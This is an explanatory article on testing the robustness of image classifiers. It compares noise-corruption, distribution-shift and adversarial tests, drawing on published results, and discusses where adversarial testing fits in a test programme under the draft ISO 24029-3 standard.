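# Adversarial testing of neural networks after noise and distribution-shift testing

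## What noise, distribution-shift and adversarial tests each measure

Adversarial testing searches for inputs that make a trained neural network fail, within stated limits on what the searcher may change. It is one measure of robustness, which is how well a model keeps working when its inputs differ from its training data. Two other robustness tests are widely used. A noise test measures average performance on inputs degraded by random noise or common corruptions such as blur, chosen without reference to the model. A shift test, which much of the literature calls out-of-distribution evaluation, measures performance on data drawn from a different distribution than the training data. All three tests usually produce a percentage of correct answers, so their results are easy to confuse.

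### One small classifier

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) describes a network trained to recognise handwritten digits. Each image has 28 by 28 grey pixels, so the input vector, x, is a list of 784 numbers between 0 and 1. The network passes x through two layers of 100 units each, computes a score for each of the ten digits, and converts the scores into probabilities. The predicted label, f(x), is the digit with the highest probability. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine how each layer combines its inputs.

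To adjust the weights, the training procedure needs a measure of how wrong an output is, called the loss. A common choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct digit. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes. Training uses the slopes with respect to the weights and changes the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses the slopes with respect to the 784 pixels instead. Each of these slopes is the rate at which the loss rises as one pixel gets slightly brighter.

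A norm measures the size of a change to the input. Two changes to a digit image show why the choice of norm matters.

| Norm | What it measures | Every pixel changes by 0.1 | One pixel changes by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | largest change to any one value | 0.1 | 1 |
| L2 | straight-line distance | 2.8 | 1 |
| L1 | summed change | 78.4 | 1 |
| L0 | number of values changed | 784 | 1 |

The single-pixel change is ten times as large as the other change under L-infinity, but smaller under the other three norms. An adversarial test fixes one norm and a perturbation budget, epsilon (ε), which is the largest change the test allows.

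The test set consists of labelled examples that were not used in training. Test error is the share of these examples that the model gets wrong, about 2% for this network. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) explain in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* that test error is assumed to represent the error on all future examples from the same distribution. Each robustness test replaces the same-distribution condition with a different one.

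### Who chooses the input

Noise, distribution-shift and adversarial tests differ in how the test images are chosen. In a noise test, the tester fixes a set of corruption types beforehand, and a random number generator produces each instance. In a shift test, somebody collects new photographs, and the model is tested on whatever is in them. In an adversarial test, an opponent sees how the model responds to a particular image and uses the response to decide what to try next. In statistical terms, random noise is independent of both the image and the classifier, while an adversarial change depends on both (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020, *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*).

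Papers don't use these terms consistently. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) calls any deliberate modification of an existing image a "synthetic" distribution shift, which includes both random noise and adversarial examples. Other papers describe corruption benchmarks as out-of-distribution tests. It is therefore better to compare results by how the inputs were produced, not by the label.

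### The standard noise test: ImageNet-C

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs labelled with 1,000 categories. Its validation set, 50,000 images, serves most researchers as a test set. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C by applying 15 types of corruption to those images, each at five severities, which makes 75 corrupted versions of the set. The types fall into four groups:

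- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

The rules discourage training on the same corruptions.

Fog hides an object more than a change of brightness does, so hard corruptions would dominate an average of raw error rates. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore add up a model's error rates over the five severities of each corruption and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an early deep network. The average of the 15 ratios, as a percentage, is the mean corruption error, or mCE. AlexNet scores 100 by construction, and ResNet-50, a later network, scores 76.7. On clean images, ResNet-50 makes only 55% as many errors as AlexNet (23.9% against 43.5%), so it improved more on clean images than on corrupted ones. Relative mCE subtracts each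 model's clean error first to isolate the degradation, and by that measure Hendrycks and Dietterich found almost no progress from AlexNet to ResNet-50.

*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) points out that image collections scraped from the web already contain blur, noise and JPEG artefacts, so a recent model may score well on ImageNet-C because it trained on similar pictures. The paper proposes six highly artificial distortions instead, including mosaics built from other photographs and glitched horizontal bands. ImageNet-C can still measure a model's error rate on blurred photographs, but its scores are much weaker evidence of how the model would handle degradations nobody has thought of yet.

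Newer noise tests still find failures. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested vision-language models, which answer questions about an image, in 133 corrupted settings. On one question set, mild glass blur lowered accuracy by 8.1 percentage points on average, while severe darkening lowered it by 1.6. How bad an image looks to a person is evidently a poor guide to how hard it is for a model. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested six large image models from OpenAI and Meta against nine categories of everyday edits and found them generally not robust.

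### A shift test: photographing ImageNet again

The ImageNet replication by Recht and colleagues is an especially good example of a shift test on naturally collected data, because they tried to avoid any shift. They collected 10,000 new test images, known as ImageNetV2, from Flickr, the original source, using images uploaded in a similar period. They hired labellers on the same crowdsourcing platform and gave them the same instructions. Every model they tested did worse on the new images, most by 11 to 14 percentage points. ResNet-152's accuracy fell from 78.3% to 67.0%.

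Luck cannot explain a gap of that size, since a sample of 10,000 measures accuracy to within about one point. The results also count against overfitting. If a decade of tuning against the same test set had adapted models to its particular images, the most heavily tuned models should have lost the most accuracy. Instead, the ranking barely changed, and each point gained on the old set went with about 1.1 points on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. They could recover the original accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest candidates, so the result of a shift test can depend heavily on small decisions in data collection.

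Reading the result takes some care too. Suppose one model falls from 80% to 75% under a shift and another from 90% to 76%. The second is still the more accurate on the shifted data, yet it lost far more. Taori and colleagues handle this by fitting a curve, β, that predicts shifted accuracy from standard accuracy across ordinary models, and crediting a model only with what it achieves above the curve:

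effective robustness = (accuracy on shifted data) − β(accuracy on standard data)

Some noise and shift tests resemble adversarial tests. ImageNet-A consists of unmodified photographs that its makers kept because a ResNet-50 misclassified them. The set is now fixed, and nobody searches for images that fool the model being tested, so for any other model it works as a shift test. Saxena and colleagues report a "worst-case drop", the largest loss over their 133 settings, but the result for each setting is still an average over many images, with a corruption chosen in advance and not adapted to the model.

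### The formulas side by side

Let D be the distribution of ordinary labelled images, D′ a shifted distribution, and c a corruption drawn from a set C. As in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), let E be the error set, meaning all points in input space that the model misclassifies, and let d(x, E) be the distance from an image x to the nearest point in E.

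| Test | Quantity | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | mean over c from C of P[f(c(x)) = y], with (x, y) from D | the average share of corrupted images that the model gets right |
| Shift | P[f(x) = y], with (x, y) from D′ | the share of images from elsewhere that it gets right |
| Adversarial | P[d(x, E) > ε], with x from D | the share of ordinary images with no error anywhere within ε |

The noise formula comes from Hendrycks and Dietterich, who say it measures average-case performance, whereas adversarial robustness measures worst-case performance. Their definition weights each corruption by how often it occurs in the real world, but the mCE weights all 15 corruptions equally. An operator of harbour cameras would be right to give fog more weight.

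The adversarial formula counts an image as a success only if the model gives the right label at every point within ε of it. One misclassified point makes the image a failure, whereas in the noise formula one misclassified draw in a thousand lowers the image's score by only a thousandth. An image that the model already gets wrong fails at any ε, because the unaltered image is at distance zero from itself. The formula also assumes that changes within ε don't change the correct label, which is reasonable for a faint alteration to a photograph and less so for a large one.

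Hendrycks and Dietterich write the adversarial quantity slightly differently, with the minimum over changes outside the probability. Taken literally, their formula describes an attacker who must pick a single change and apply it to all images. In the version from Ford and colleagues, the attacker can pick a different change for each image, as in most adversarial tests.

A generally inaccurate model will do badly on all three tests. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025), which scores 326 classifiers, therefore divides each classifier's results by its accuracy on clean images. This separates fragility from general inaccuracy but hides the absolute numbers.

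### Why sampling is enough for one and useless for the other

A network's average accuracy on corrupted images is easy to estimate by repeatedly drawing an image and a corruption and recording whether the network's answer is right. The precision of the estimate depends on the number of draws and hardly at all on how many pixels an image has. The same is true of a shift test once someone has collected the data.

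A claim about every point within ε can't be verified by checking each point. If an attacker may raise each of a digit's 784 pixels by one grey level, lower it by one or leave it unchanged, there are already 3^784 possible images, or about 10^374. Checking a few thousand at random reveals very little, because errors can be present but extremely rare. Szegedy and colleagues compared changes found by search with random noise on the digit network. The searched changes, averaging about 0.06 per pixel, raised its error on the test images to 100%. Random noise of about the same size gave an error of 2.2%, compared with 2% without noise.

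So the tester has to search, and the gradient tells the search which way to go. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues give the two usual ways of posing the problem. One fixes the budget and looks for the change r that makes the loss as large as possible:

maximise loss(x + r, y) subject to ‖r‖ ≤ ε

The other looks for the smallest change that alters the label:

minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) ≠ f(x)

Neither can be solved exactly for a network of realistic size. Ford and colleagues acknowledge this in their work on how errors in noise relate to adversarial examples. They needed d(x, E), so they ran a gradient-based search and reported the nearest error it found.

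A noise score can be too high or too low, and testing more samples reduces this uncertainty. An adversarial score can only overstate robustness, because every error the search finds is real but the search may miss others. Without a mathematical proof, measured robustness is therefore only an upper limit on the true figure for the images tested.

### Where adversarial examples came from

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, within stated limits, to make the model give a wrong or forbidden output. The idea is older than deep learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces early instances to 1988 and to work in 2004 on fooling linear spam filters. In 2013 two groups independently developed the modern method, which follows the model's gradients to find such inputs.

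One group worked in computer security. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first appeared in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues attacked classifiers that flag malicious PDF files by counting keywords. Removing an object from a PDF tends to break the file, so they allowed the attacker only to add keywords, up to a fixed number. Adding five to ten keywords was enough to get past a linear classifier almost every time. The other group, Szegedy and colleagues, was studying what neural networks learn. They looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give it a label of their choosing. For every network and every sample they tried, they found a change that was hard to see. In one set of pictures, the network classified every altered image as an ostrich. They coined the term "adversarial examples" for such images.

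Both groups left the training data and weights unchanged and altered only the inputs to a finished model. Vassilev and colleagues call this evasion, and adversarial tests simulate it. Poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker tampers with the training data or the model itself so that the finished model misbehaves. In privacy attacks and model extraction, the attacker wants to recover the training data or copy the model, and may not care whether the model's answers are right.

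## Why good results on noise and shifted data do not settle the adversarial question

A classifier can correctly label 99% of the noisy versions of a picture and still mislabel an image very close to the clean picture. This is mostly because an image has thousands of pixels, and in a space with that many dimensions, random noise almost never points toward the nearby error.

### How close the nearest error is

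Ford and colleagues start with a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight, adds the results and chooses a label by whether the total exceeds a threshold. Its decision boundary, where the label changes, is a plane. Suppose the model classifies a clean image x₀ correctly and misclassifies every point on the other side of the plane. Those points form the error set E, which is a half-space, and the distance from x₀ to the nearest error, d(x₀, E), is the L2 distance from x₀ to the plane.

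Now add an independent Gaussian random number with standard deviation σ to each pixel, and let μ be the share of noisy copies that the model gets wrong. For a linear model, μ and σ fix the distance exactly:

1. Only movement perpendicular to the plane can carry the image across it. Movement parallel to the plane has no effect on the label.
2. Gaussian noise has the same spread in every direction. Its perpendicular part is therefore a single Gaussian number with standard deviation σ, whether the image has three pixels or three million.
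3. The noisy copy is an error when that number exceeds d(x₀, E). If Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, then μ = Φ(−d(x₀, E)/σ).
4. Solving for the distance gives

d(x₀, E) = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

The inverse normal function, Φ⁻¹, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Φ⁻¹(μ) is negative when μ is below one half, so the distance is positive.

Ford and colleagues work through a case with 1% errors at σ = 0.1. Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so the nearest error is 0.23 from the image. A typical noisy copy is much further away, because each of the image's n values adds about σ² to the squared length of the noise, giving a length of about σ√n. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, has 3,072 values, so the noise has a length of 5.54, about 24 times the distance to the nearest error. In three dimensions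 the noise would have a length of only 0.17, less than the distance to the error, so the error would not seem surprisingly close.

A change of length 0.23, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, alters each value by about 0.004, roughly one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels.

### What a clean noise result leaves open

Suppose a tester makes 10,000 noisy copies of one image at σ = 0.1 and the model gets every one of them right. The true failure rate could still be about 0.03%, since a model with that rate would come through 10,000 draws without a failure about one time in twenty. On the half-space model, a rate of 0.03% puts an error at a distance of 0.34. More samples help very slowly:

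| Failure rate in noise (σ = 0.1) | Distance to nearest error, half-space model | Failure-free samples needed to rule out a higher rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.23 | 300 |
| 0.03% | 0.34 | 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 | 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | 0.60 | 3 billion |

Ten million times as much testing moves the nearest possible error from 0.23 to 0.60.

Heavier noise probes farther, because the distance to the nearest error grows in proportion to σ for a given error rate, but the model then has to be almost perfect in heavy noise. Ford and colleagues calculate that even at σ = 0.6, the error rate would have to be below 10⁻¹⁵ for the nearest error to be more than 5.0 away, and changes smaller than 5 are almost invisible on ImageNet pictures. Real networks have far higher error rates. One they trained on CIFAR-10 images with noise at σ = 0.15 got 99.9% of the noisy training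 images right but only 77.5% of the noisy test images.

An ordinary noise test averages over many images, so it provides even less information about any one of them. Ford and colleagues, however, measured failure rates image by image for a CIFAR-10 network trained and tested at σ = 0.1. About 40% of the test images had a failure rate of at least one in a thousand. Under the half-space model, this means that the nearest error to each of those images is at most 0.31 away.

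All of these distances take the half-space for granted. If a network has a small pocket of errors near an image, noise may practically never land in it, and the sampled failure rate then puts no lower limit on the distance at all. (Randomised smoothing does get a guarantee out of noise samples, but for a modified classifier that takes a vote over noisy copies.)

### Between random noise and a full search

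Neural networks have curved boundaries, so the linear result needs extending. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, asked how far an image has to move before its label changes if it may move only within a randomly chosen subspace of m dimensions. With m = 1, the image can move only along a single random line, which is their version of random noise. With m = n, the search may use every direction and is fully adversarial. In between, the search is adversarial within a random slice of the space. They found that

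distance within the subspace ≈ √(n/m) × adversarial distance

For a linear model, the shortest path to the decision boundary is perpendicular to it. A random m-dimensional subspace of the n-dimensional input space contains only part of a unit vector in that direction, with a length of about √(m/n), so the shortest path within the subspace is about √(n/m) times as long. Along a single random direction, the distance to the boundary is about √n times the shortest distance, or about 400 times for the ImageNet classifiers in the study.

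Partial searches can be effective because the size of the change needed grows only with the square root of the factor by which the dimensions are reduced. An attacker confined to a random 1% of the dimensions needs a change only ten times as large as an unconfined attacker does, and in a detailed photograph that change may still be invisible. Fawzi and colleagues demonstrated this with a change made entirely of copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at various sizes and positions. It changed a photograph's label, and the altered picture looked the same as the original.

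For nonlinear classifiers the result holds with high probability if the boundary is flat enough. To measure curvature, Fawzi and colleagues fit the largest possible ball against each point of the boundary without crossing it. The curvature, κ, is one divided by the radius of the smallest such ball. The condition is roughly

κ × adversarial distance ≤ 0.2 × m/n

and under it the true factor lies between about 0.9 and 1.5 times √(n/m) when m is large. This is a demanding condition. For a search in one thousandth of the dimensions, the smallest ball needs a radius about 5,000 times the adversarial distance. Fawzi and colleagues could not estimate κ directly in so many dimensions. They plotted two-dimensional slices of the boundaries of three networks, and the curvature visible in one set of slices satisfied the condition at about one thousandth of the dimensions. The direct measurements are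 more persuasive. Across four networks, with 1,000 images each, the average distance was between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted one for every subspace size they tried, down to 1% of the dimensions.

*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extended the √n factor to other kinds of noise, including the rounding errors that arise when a camera stores brightness in discrete steps. The paper also shows that the factor disappears when a linear classifier uses only one pixel and the norm is L-infinity. Random noise is then about as damaging as the worst possible change, because only the change to that pixel matters. The gap between noise and attack depends on the classifier combining many inputs, as image classifiers do.

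A later experiment allows a rough check on a larger network. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) found that the Gaussian noise needed to make a ResNet-50 misclassify an ImageNet picture had a median L2 length of 39.0. When they attacked the same type of network with an L2 budget of 0.12, its accuracy fell to 41.1%, so more than half of the images had an error within that distance. The median noise length is therefore at least 325 times the median distance to the nearest error, and √n for this network's input is 388.

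### Are noise errors and adversarial examples the same thing?

Ford and colleagues argue that errors in noise and adversarial examples come from the same set of misclassified inputs, and that adversarial examples are the ones nearest the original input. On this view, nothing about the decision boundary needs a special explanation, because the nearest errors are about where a flat boundary would put them, given how often the network fails in noise.

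They first compared the formula with real networks. For each test image, they found the σ at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies. They then searched for the nearest error using projected gradient descent (PGD), which follows the gradient in small steps and stays within the budget. They tested CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks with ordinary training and with training on noisy images. They also tested a CIFAR-10 network with adversarial training, which uses adversarial examples generated during training. Most results lay close to the half-space line. The adversarially trained network deviated from it most, and its nearest errors were further away than predicted.

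The second part of the argument is a theorem, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which holds whatever the shape of the boundary. If Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ around x₀ lands in the error set with probability μ, and μ is below one half, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σ Φ⁻¹(μ), with equality when the error set is a half-space. For a model that fails on 1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.1, at least half of the noisy copies are within 0.23 of an error, including many that the model gets right. No defence can raise this bound without reducing the failures in noise. Ford and colleagues estimated the median distance for five networks, using 1,000 noisy copies of each test image, and found that all five were already close to the theoretical maximum.

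The pattern broke down on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. An adversarially trained network that resisted small L-infinity changes did worse in noise than an ordinary one:

| Test on MNIST | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.3 | 96.9% | 78.2% |
| Pepper noise on a fifth of pixels | 81.4% | 27.5% |

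The probable reason is that this network learned to threshold its input. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white, so rounding each pixel to one or the other erases any small change. Gaussian noise at σ = 0.3 is large enough to push about one black pixel in twenty past the midpoint, and thresholding does not remove pepper noise, which turns whole pixels black. The network did resist small changes, but only under one norm. Its boundary is far from flat, so the half-space formula does not apply to it.

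Even where the pattern holds, the adversarial test is still needed. The theorem gives an upper limit on how far away the nearest error can be. A model that often fails in noise must have errors close to its noisy images, but a model with no observed failures may have them too. A noise test can therefore provide evidence against a model's adversarial robustness but cannot establish it. The theorem also concerns distances from noisy images, whereas most adversarial tests start from clean ones.

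The half-space estimate can be badly wrong for single images too. Ford and colleagues describe a panda photograph that an ImageNet network labelled "miniature poodle" in 0.1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.08. The formula puts the nearest "miniature poodle" error at 0.246, reasonably close to the 0.189 that a search for that label found. But a search that accepted any wrong label found "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024, so a tester who relied on the noise result would have overstated the safe distance tenfold.

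Ford and colleagues recommend that anyone who builds a defence also report corruption results, partly because testing on noise is an easy way to check suspicious defences. They do not propose dropping adversarial tests.

### Training against one test can hurt another

If the two kinds of error were fully interchangeable, any training that reduced one would reduce the other. Ford and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10-C, which applies ImageNet-C's corruptions and a few similar ones to CIFAR-10. The figures are accuracies averaged over five severities, except in the last row:

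| Corruption | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Training on noise (σ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Shot noise | 59.3% | 82.8% | 91.8% |
| Glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | 71.5% |
| Contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | 58.9% |
| Contrast, most severe | 85.7% | 55.3% | 19.4% |

The overall average supports their argument, since adversarial training raised it by almost five points. But it also lowered accuracy by 30 points on the most severe loss of contrast and by 32 points on the thickest fog (from 76.6% to 44.2%). Ford and colleagues leave the reason open. A good adversarial score is therefore not evidence that a model will be accurate on foggy images.

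On ImageNet, adversarial training lowered even the average accuracy on corrupted images. Rusak and colleagues found that an adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 29.1% on ImageNet-C, compared with 39.2% for an ordinary one. For the larger ResNet-152, accuracy fell from 45.0% to 35.0%. They present this as a disagreement with Ford and colleagues, who had no adversarially trained ImageNet network to test. Part of the drop reflects a general loss of accuracy, since the adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored only 60.5% on clean images, against about 76% for the ordinary one. Its accuracy on corrupted images was about 48% of its clean accuracy, compared with about 52% for the ordinary network, but users with corrupted images would still see the full ten-point loss on average.

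Rusak and colleagues also tested how noise training affects adversarial robustness. They trained a ResNet-50 against a second network that kept adjusting the noise distribution to make it as harmful as possible. The median amount of Gaussian noise needed to fool the classifier rose from 39.0 to 136.7. They then attacked it with an L-infinity budget of 0.001, which is about a quarter of one brightness step and too small for an ordinary image file to record.

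| ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack (L-infinity, ε = 0.001) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 75.2% | 18.1% |
| Noise training as above | 75.7% | 28.6% |
| Adversarial training | 60.5% | 58.5% |

Noise training helped a little, as the half-space picture predicts, but a network that could withstand three and a half times as much noise still lost 47 percentage points of accuracy when its inputs were changed imperceptibly.

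Corruption scores can depend heavily on how the test images are stored. Ford and colleagues tested an ImageNet network on the strongest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. Its accuracy was 57% when they applied the noise in memory but 10% on the published files, which store the noisy images as JPEGs. Comparing noise results from two papers therefore requires knowing which version each one used.

### Natural shifts and recent vision models

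Shift tests are less closely related to adversarial tests than noise tests are, because the half-space formula does not apply to photographs taken in a different place. Whether robustness carries over between shift tests and adversarial tests is an empirical question. Taori and colleagues made the first large attempt to answer it in 2020, testing 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. They found that robustness to artificial changes, including adversarial ones, was at best a weak predictor of robustness to natural shifts.

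Two video tests were a partial exception. They score a model on its worst answer among about 20 neighbouring frames, and adversarially trained models scored on average 6.7 and 4.9 points higher than expected from their accuracy on single frames. Some carry-over is unsurprising, because these tests include a small worst-case search. The adversarially trained models were still less accurate than an ordinary ResNet-50 on both tests, by 8.5 and 0.7 points on average, because the training had reduced their overall accuracy.

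*Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (2022) studied models pre-trained on ImageNet and then adapted to other data. It found that errors under attack correlated closely with errors under artificial corruptions. They also correlated with errors on natural shifts, but clean accuracy fully explained that correlation. If two models had equal clean accuracy, their adversarial results gave almost no further information about how they would handle natural shifts. *CNS-Bench* (2025), which varies the strength of a shift gradually, also found that accuracy under shift largely followed clean accuracy. Larger models did better under shift, and their higher clean accuracy accounted for the gain.

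In the broadest recent comparison, which covered 326 classifiers, Hesse and colleagues found no statistically significant correlation between adversarial robustness and robustness to corruptions (p = 0.84) or to shifts (p = 0.15). When they repeated the calculation on a smaller set of models, chosen to match earlier work that had reported a positive link, they found strong correlations of 0.65 and 0.69. The correlation therefore depends heavily on which models are included.

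The relationship also depends on the type of network. Among convolutional networks, which pass small filters over the image, the more adversarially robust models tended to do worse on corruptions and shifts. Among Transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate the patches to one another, they tended to do better. The negative relationship appeared in convolutional networks trained on the standard 1,000-category ImageNet, but not in those trained on a larger version with about 21,000 categories. A pool of models can therefore show no overall correlation even when groups within it show opposite ones.

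Hesse and colleagues' matched comparisons are more useful to a tester than the correlations, because they isolate one change in how a model was built. Scores are shares of clean accuracy, averaged over each group:

| Change | Models per group | Adversarial | Corruptions | Shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary to adversarial training | 11 | 0.12 → 0.52 | 0.66 → 0.62 | 0.60 → 0.63 |
| Transformers: standard to larger ImageNet | 16 | 0.21 → 0.17 | 0.69 → 0.75 | 0.61 → 0.69 |
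| Image-only to vision-language model | 24 | 0.18 → 0.10 | 0.62 → 0.60 | 0.56 → 1.00 |
| Ordinary to a 600-epoch training recipe | 19 | 0.12 → 0.47 | 0.50 → 0.06 | 0.52 → 0.31 |

The second row is the clearest warning against relying on noise and shift results. More training data improved both, while adversarial robustness fell. The vision-language models, which classify an image by comparing it with the written name of each category, kept all of their accuracy on sketches, silhouettes and other unusual renderings, but were no harder to attack than image-only models and probably easier. The evidence for the two adversarial declines is fairly weak (p below 0.2 for both), but there is no sign of an improvement to match the gains on shifted data.

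The adversarial scores in the last row should be read with caution because they come from two fairly simple gradient attacks. Under AutoAttack, a stronger set of four attacks, the models trained for 600 epochs kept only 0.05 of their clean accuracy, compared with 0.03 for ordinary models, so most of their apparent robustness disappeared. Hesse and colleagues recalculated the correlations with AutoAttack, and the statistically significant correlations led to the same conclusions.

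Models can also rank differently on corruption and adversarial tests. In *Robust ART* (2021), Tang, Gong and colleagues trained 49 network designs with the same settings, so that only the design varied. The five best under AutoAttack were all Transformers, while the five best on ImageNet-C were all convolutional networks. Hesse and colleagues, who tested newer models with less uniform training, found that Transformers did better on corruptions too. A model chosen for its corruption score could therefore have good or poor adversarial robustness, depending on which models were compared.

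The harm from adversarial training also varies. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) tested 55 ImageNet models and found a trade-off, within any one architecture, between adversarial robustness and robustness to natural changes. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) examined smaller attack budgets and found counterexamples to the claim that adversarial training harms performance under shift. The effect can depend on the attack budget (ε) chosen for training, so a team that adversarially trains a model after it passes noise and shift tests needs to run those tests again.

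## Where the adversarial stage falls in a test programme

Adversarial testing normally belongs after the noise and shift tests, once developers do not expect to change the model again. There are good reasons to depart from this order, and neither the draft international standard on robustness testing nor EU law requires it.

### Why noise and shift tests usually come first

Noise and shift tests take less computing than adversarial tests, but they save more labour than computing. A full run of ImageNet-C takes 75 forward passes per image (a forward pass is one run of the network from input to output). A gradient attack of 100 steps takes 100 forward passes and 100 backward passes, which compute the gradients, and careful testers repeat it from several starting points. A team can reuse the same corrupted images for every model, but it may have to redesign an attack for each one. When an attack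 fails, the team also has to check whether the attack itself was at fault. New photographs for a shift test can be expensive to collect, but each further model then needs only one forward pass per photograph.

A model that fails the noise and distribution-shift tests will make errors even without an attacker. If a harbour camera's classifier mislabels a third of its images in fog, the team will have to retrain it anyway, so adversarial testing of the old weights would be largely wasted effort.

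The earlier results also help the tester interpret an attack. Suppose an attack with an L2 budget of 0.5 lowers a model's accuracy from 95% to 60%. Random noise of the same length shows how much of that loss comes from the size of the change alone. Szegedy and colleagues made this comparison on their digit network and found that nearly all the damage came from the attack's search for a harmful change, not from the size of the change.

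Noise can also reveal a broken attack. An attack that causes fewer errors than random noise within the same budget must be missing some, because it could have used the noisy images. The half-space formula gives a rougher check. If the estimated distance to the nearest error is well within the budget for most images, but the attack finds hardly any errors, the attack may be broken.

### When the attack should come earlier

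The main objection to a strict sequence is that problems found late can take a lot of work to fix. Adversarial training requires retraining the network, and it can reduce accuracy that the product needs, as it did for the ResNet-50 that Rusak and colleagues tested. A team that discovers this just before release may have to reconsider the network design or the product itself, then repeat the noise and shift tests on whatever it builds next. This objection is based on how retraining works rather than on measurements of the extra work, which will vary from project to project.

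For security systems, deliberate attack may also be the main risk. People who write malware choose the inputs to a malware detector and have a strong motive to search for its errors. Biggio and colleagues attacked a PDF classifier that used keyword counts. Showing that it tolerated random changes to those counts would have provided little evidence that it was secure, so a tester with one week for such a system should spend it on adversarial testing.

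A reasonable compromise is to run a quick attack on each candidate design early on and save the full test for the version the team intends to release. Any error the quick attack finds is real, so it can rule a design out, but it can't approve one because it may miss other errors.

### What to fix before the attack begins

| Entry condition | What to record |
|---|---|
| Model version | the exact weights, and the numerical precision and software the model will run with |
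| Preprocessing | every step between the raw input and the network, such as resizing, rescaling and compression |
| Clean accuracy | the result on each unaltered test image, as well as the total |
| Noise curves | accuracy at several noise strengths, including one that matches the attack budget |
| Pass threshold | the lowest acceptable robust accuracy, which is the share of test inputs still classified correctly after every attack, at a stated ε |

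Preprocessing can change how large a perturbation ε allows. A common step subtracts 0.485 from each red value, on a scale of 0 to 1, and divides the result by 0.229. If the tester applies an L-infinity budget of ε = 0.03 after this step, the attacker can change the original red values by only 0.007, which is less than two of the usual 256 brightness levels. The model will look far more robust than it would with the same budget applied to the raw image. Storing noisy images as JPEGs can also greatly change a model's accuracy on them.

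Ordinary noise tests seldom include a noise level that matches the size of the attack. An L2 budget of 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 image corresponds to Gaussian noise with σ of about 0.009, less than a tenth of the σ = 0.1 that Ford and colleagues used. The tester will probably have to add that smaller noise level to the curve.

The tester should keep the clean results for each image. Without them, the tester cannot separate the errors the attack caused from those the network already made.

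### The draft ISO standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) has drafted a standard on statistical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks, the Draft International Standard ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3. Part 2 of the series covers mathematical proof. The ISO catalogue lists the draft at stage 40.60, the close of voting, which the Serbian standards institute's page (ISS, *ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3*) dates to 28 April 2026. This section discusses the text of 8 December 2025, which ISO circulated as subject to change.

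The draft divides robustness into in-domain and out-of-domain, where the domain is the range of inputs the system is designed for. ISO gives the example of a speech recogniser built for the German spoken in Germany. Its in-domain robustness includes coping with background speech or a poor microphone, while coping with Austrian German is out-of-domain robustness. ISO classes adversarial robustness as in-domain. This makes sense for small changes, since a photograph with an invisible alteration is still the kind of photograph the system is meant to handle.

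The ISO draft defines distribution-shift robustness separately, as the ability to generalise to data whose distribution differs statistically from that of the training data. The boundary with noise is unclear, because the draft lists recording noise as an in-domain example but reduced image clarity as an example of distribution shift. A tester who cites the draft should therefore also describe how the inputs were produced.

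The draft sets no order among noise, shift and adversarial tests. It attaches tasks to the stages of a system's life instead:

- At inception, the organisation specifies the changes that the system should withstand, how it will measure robustness, and the thresholds.
- If it sets no threshold then, it must set one during design and development, using a baseline evaluation.
- During verification and validation, it tests each kind of change separately where possible, and then in meaningful combinations.
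- At deployment, it checks whether new hardware, software or numerical precision has pushed the model past a threshold.
- In operation, it regularly collects representative data and tests against the same thresholds.

This partly addresses the concern about late findings. The attack may come late, but a team that follows the draft has to decide at the start what its model should withstand, while it can still choose a different design.

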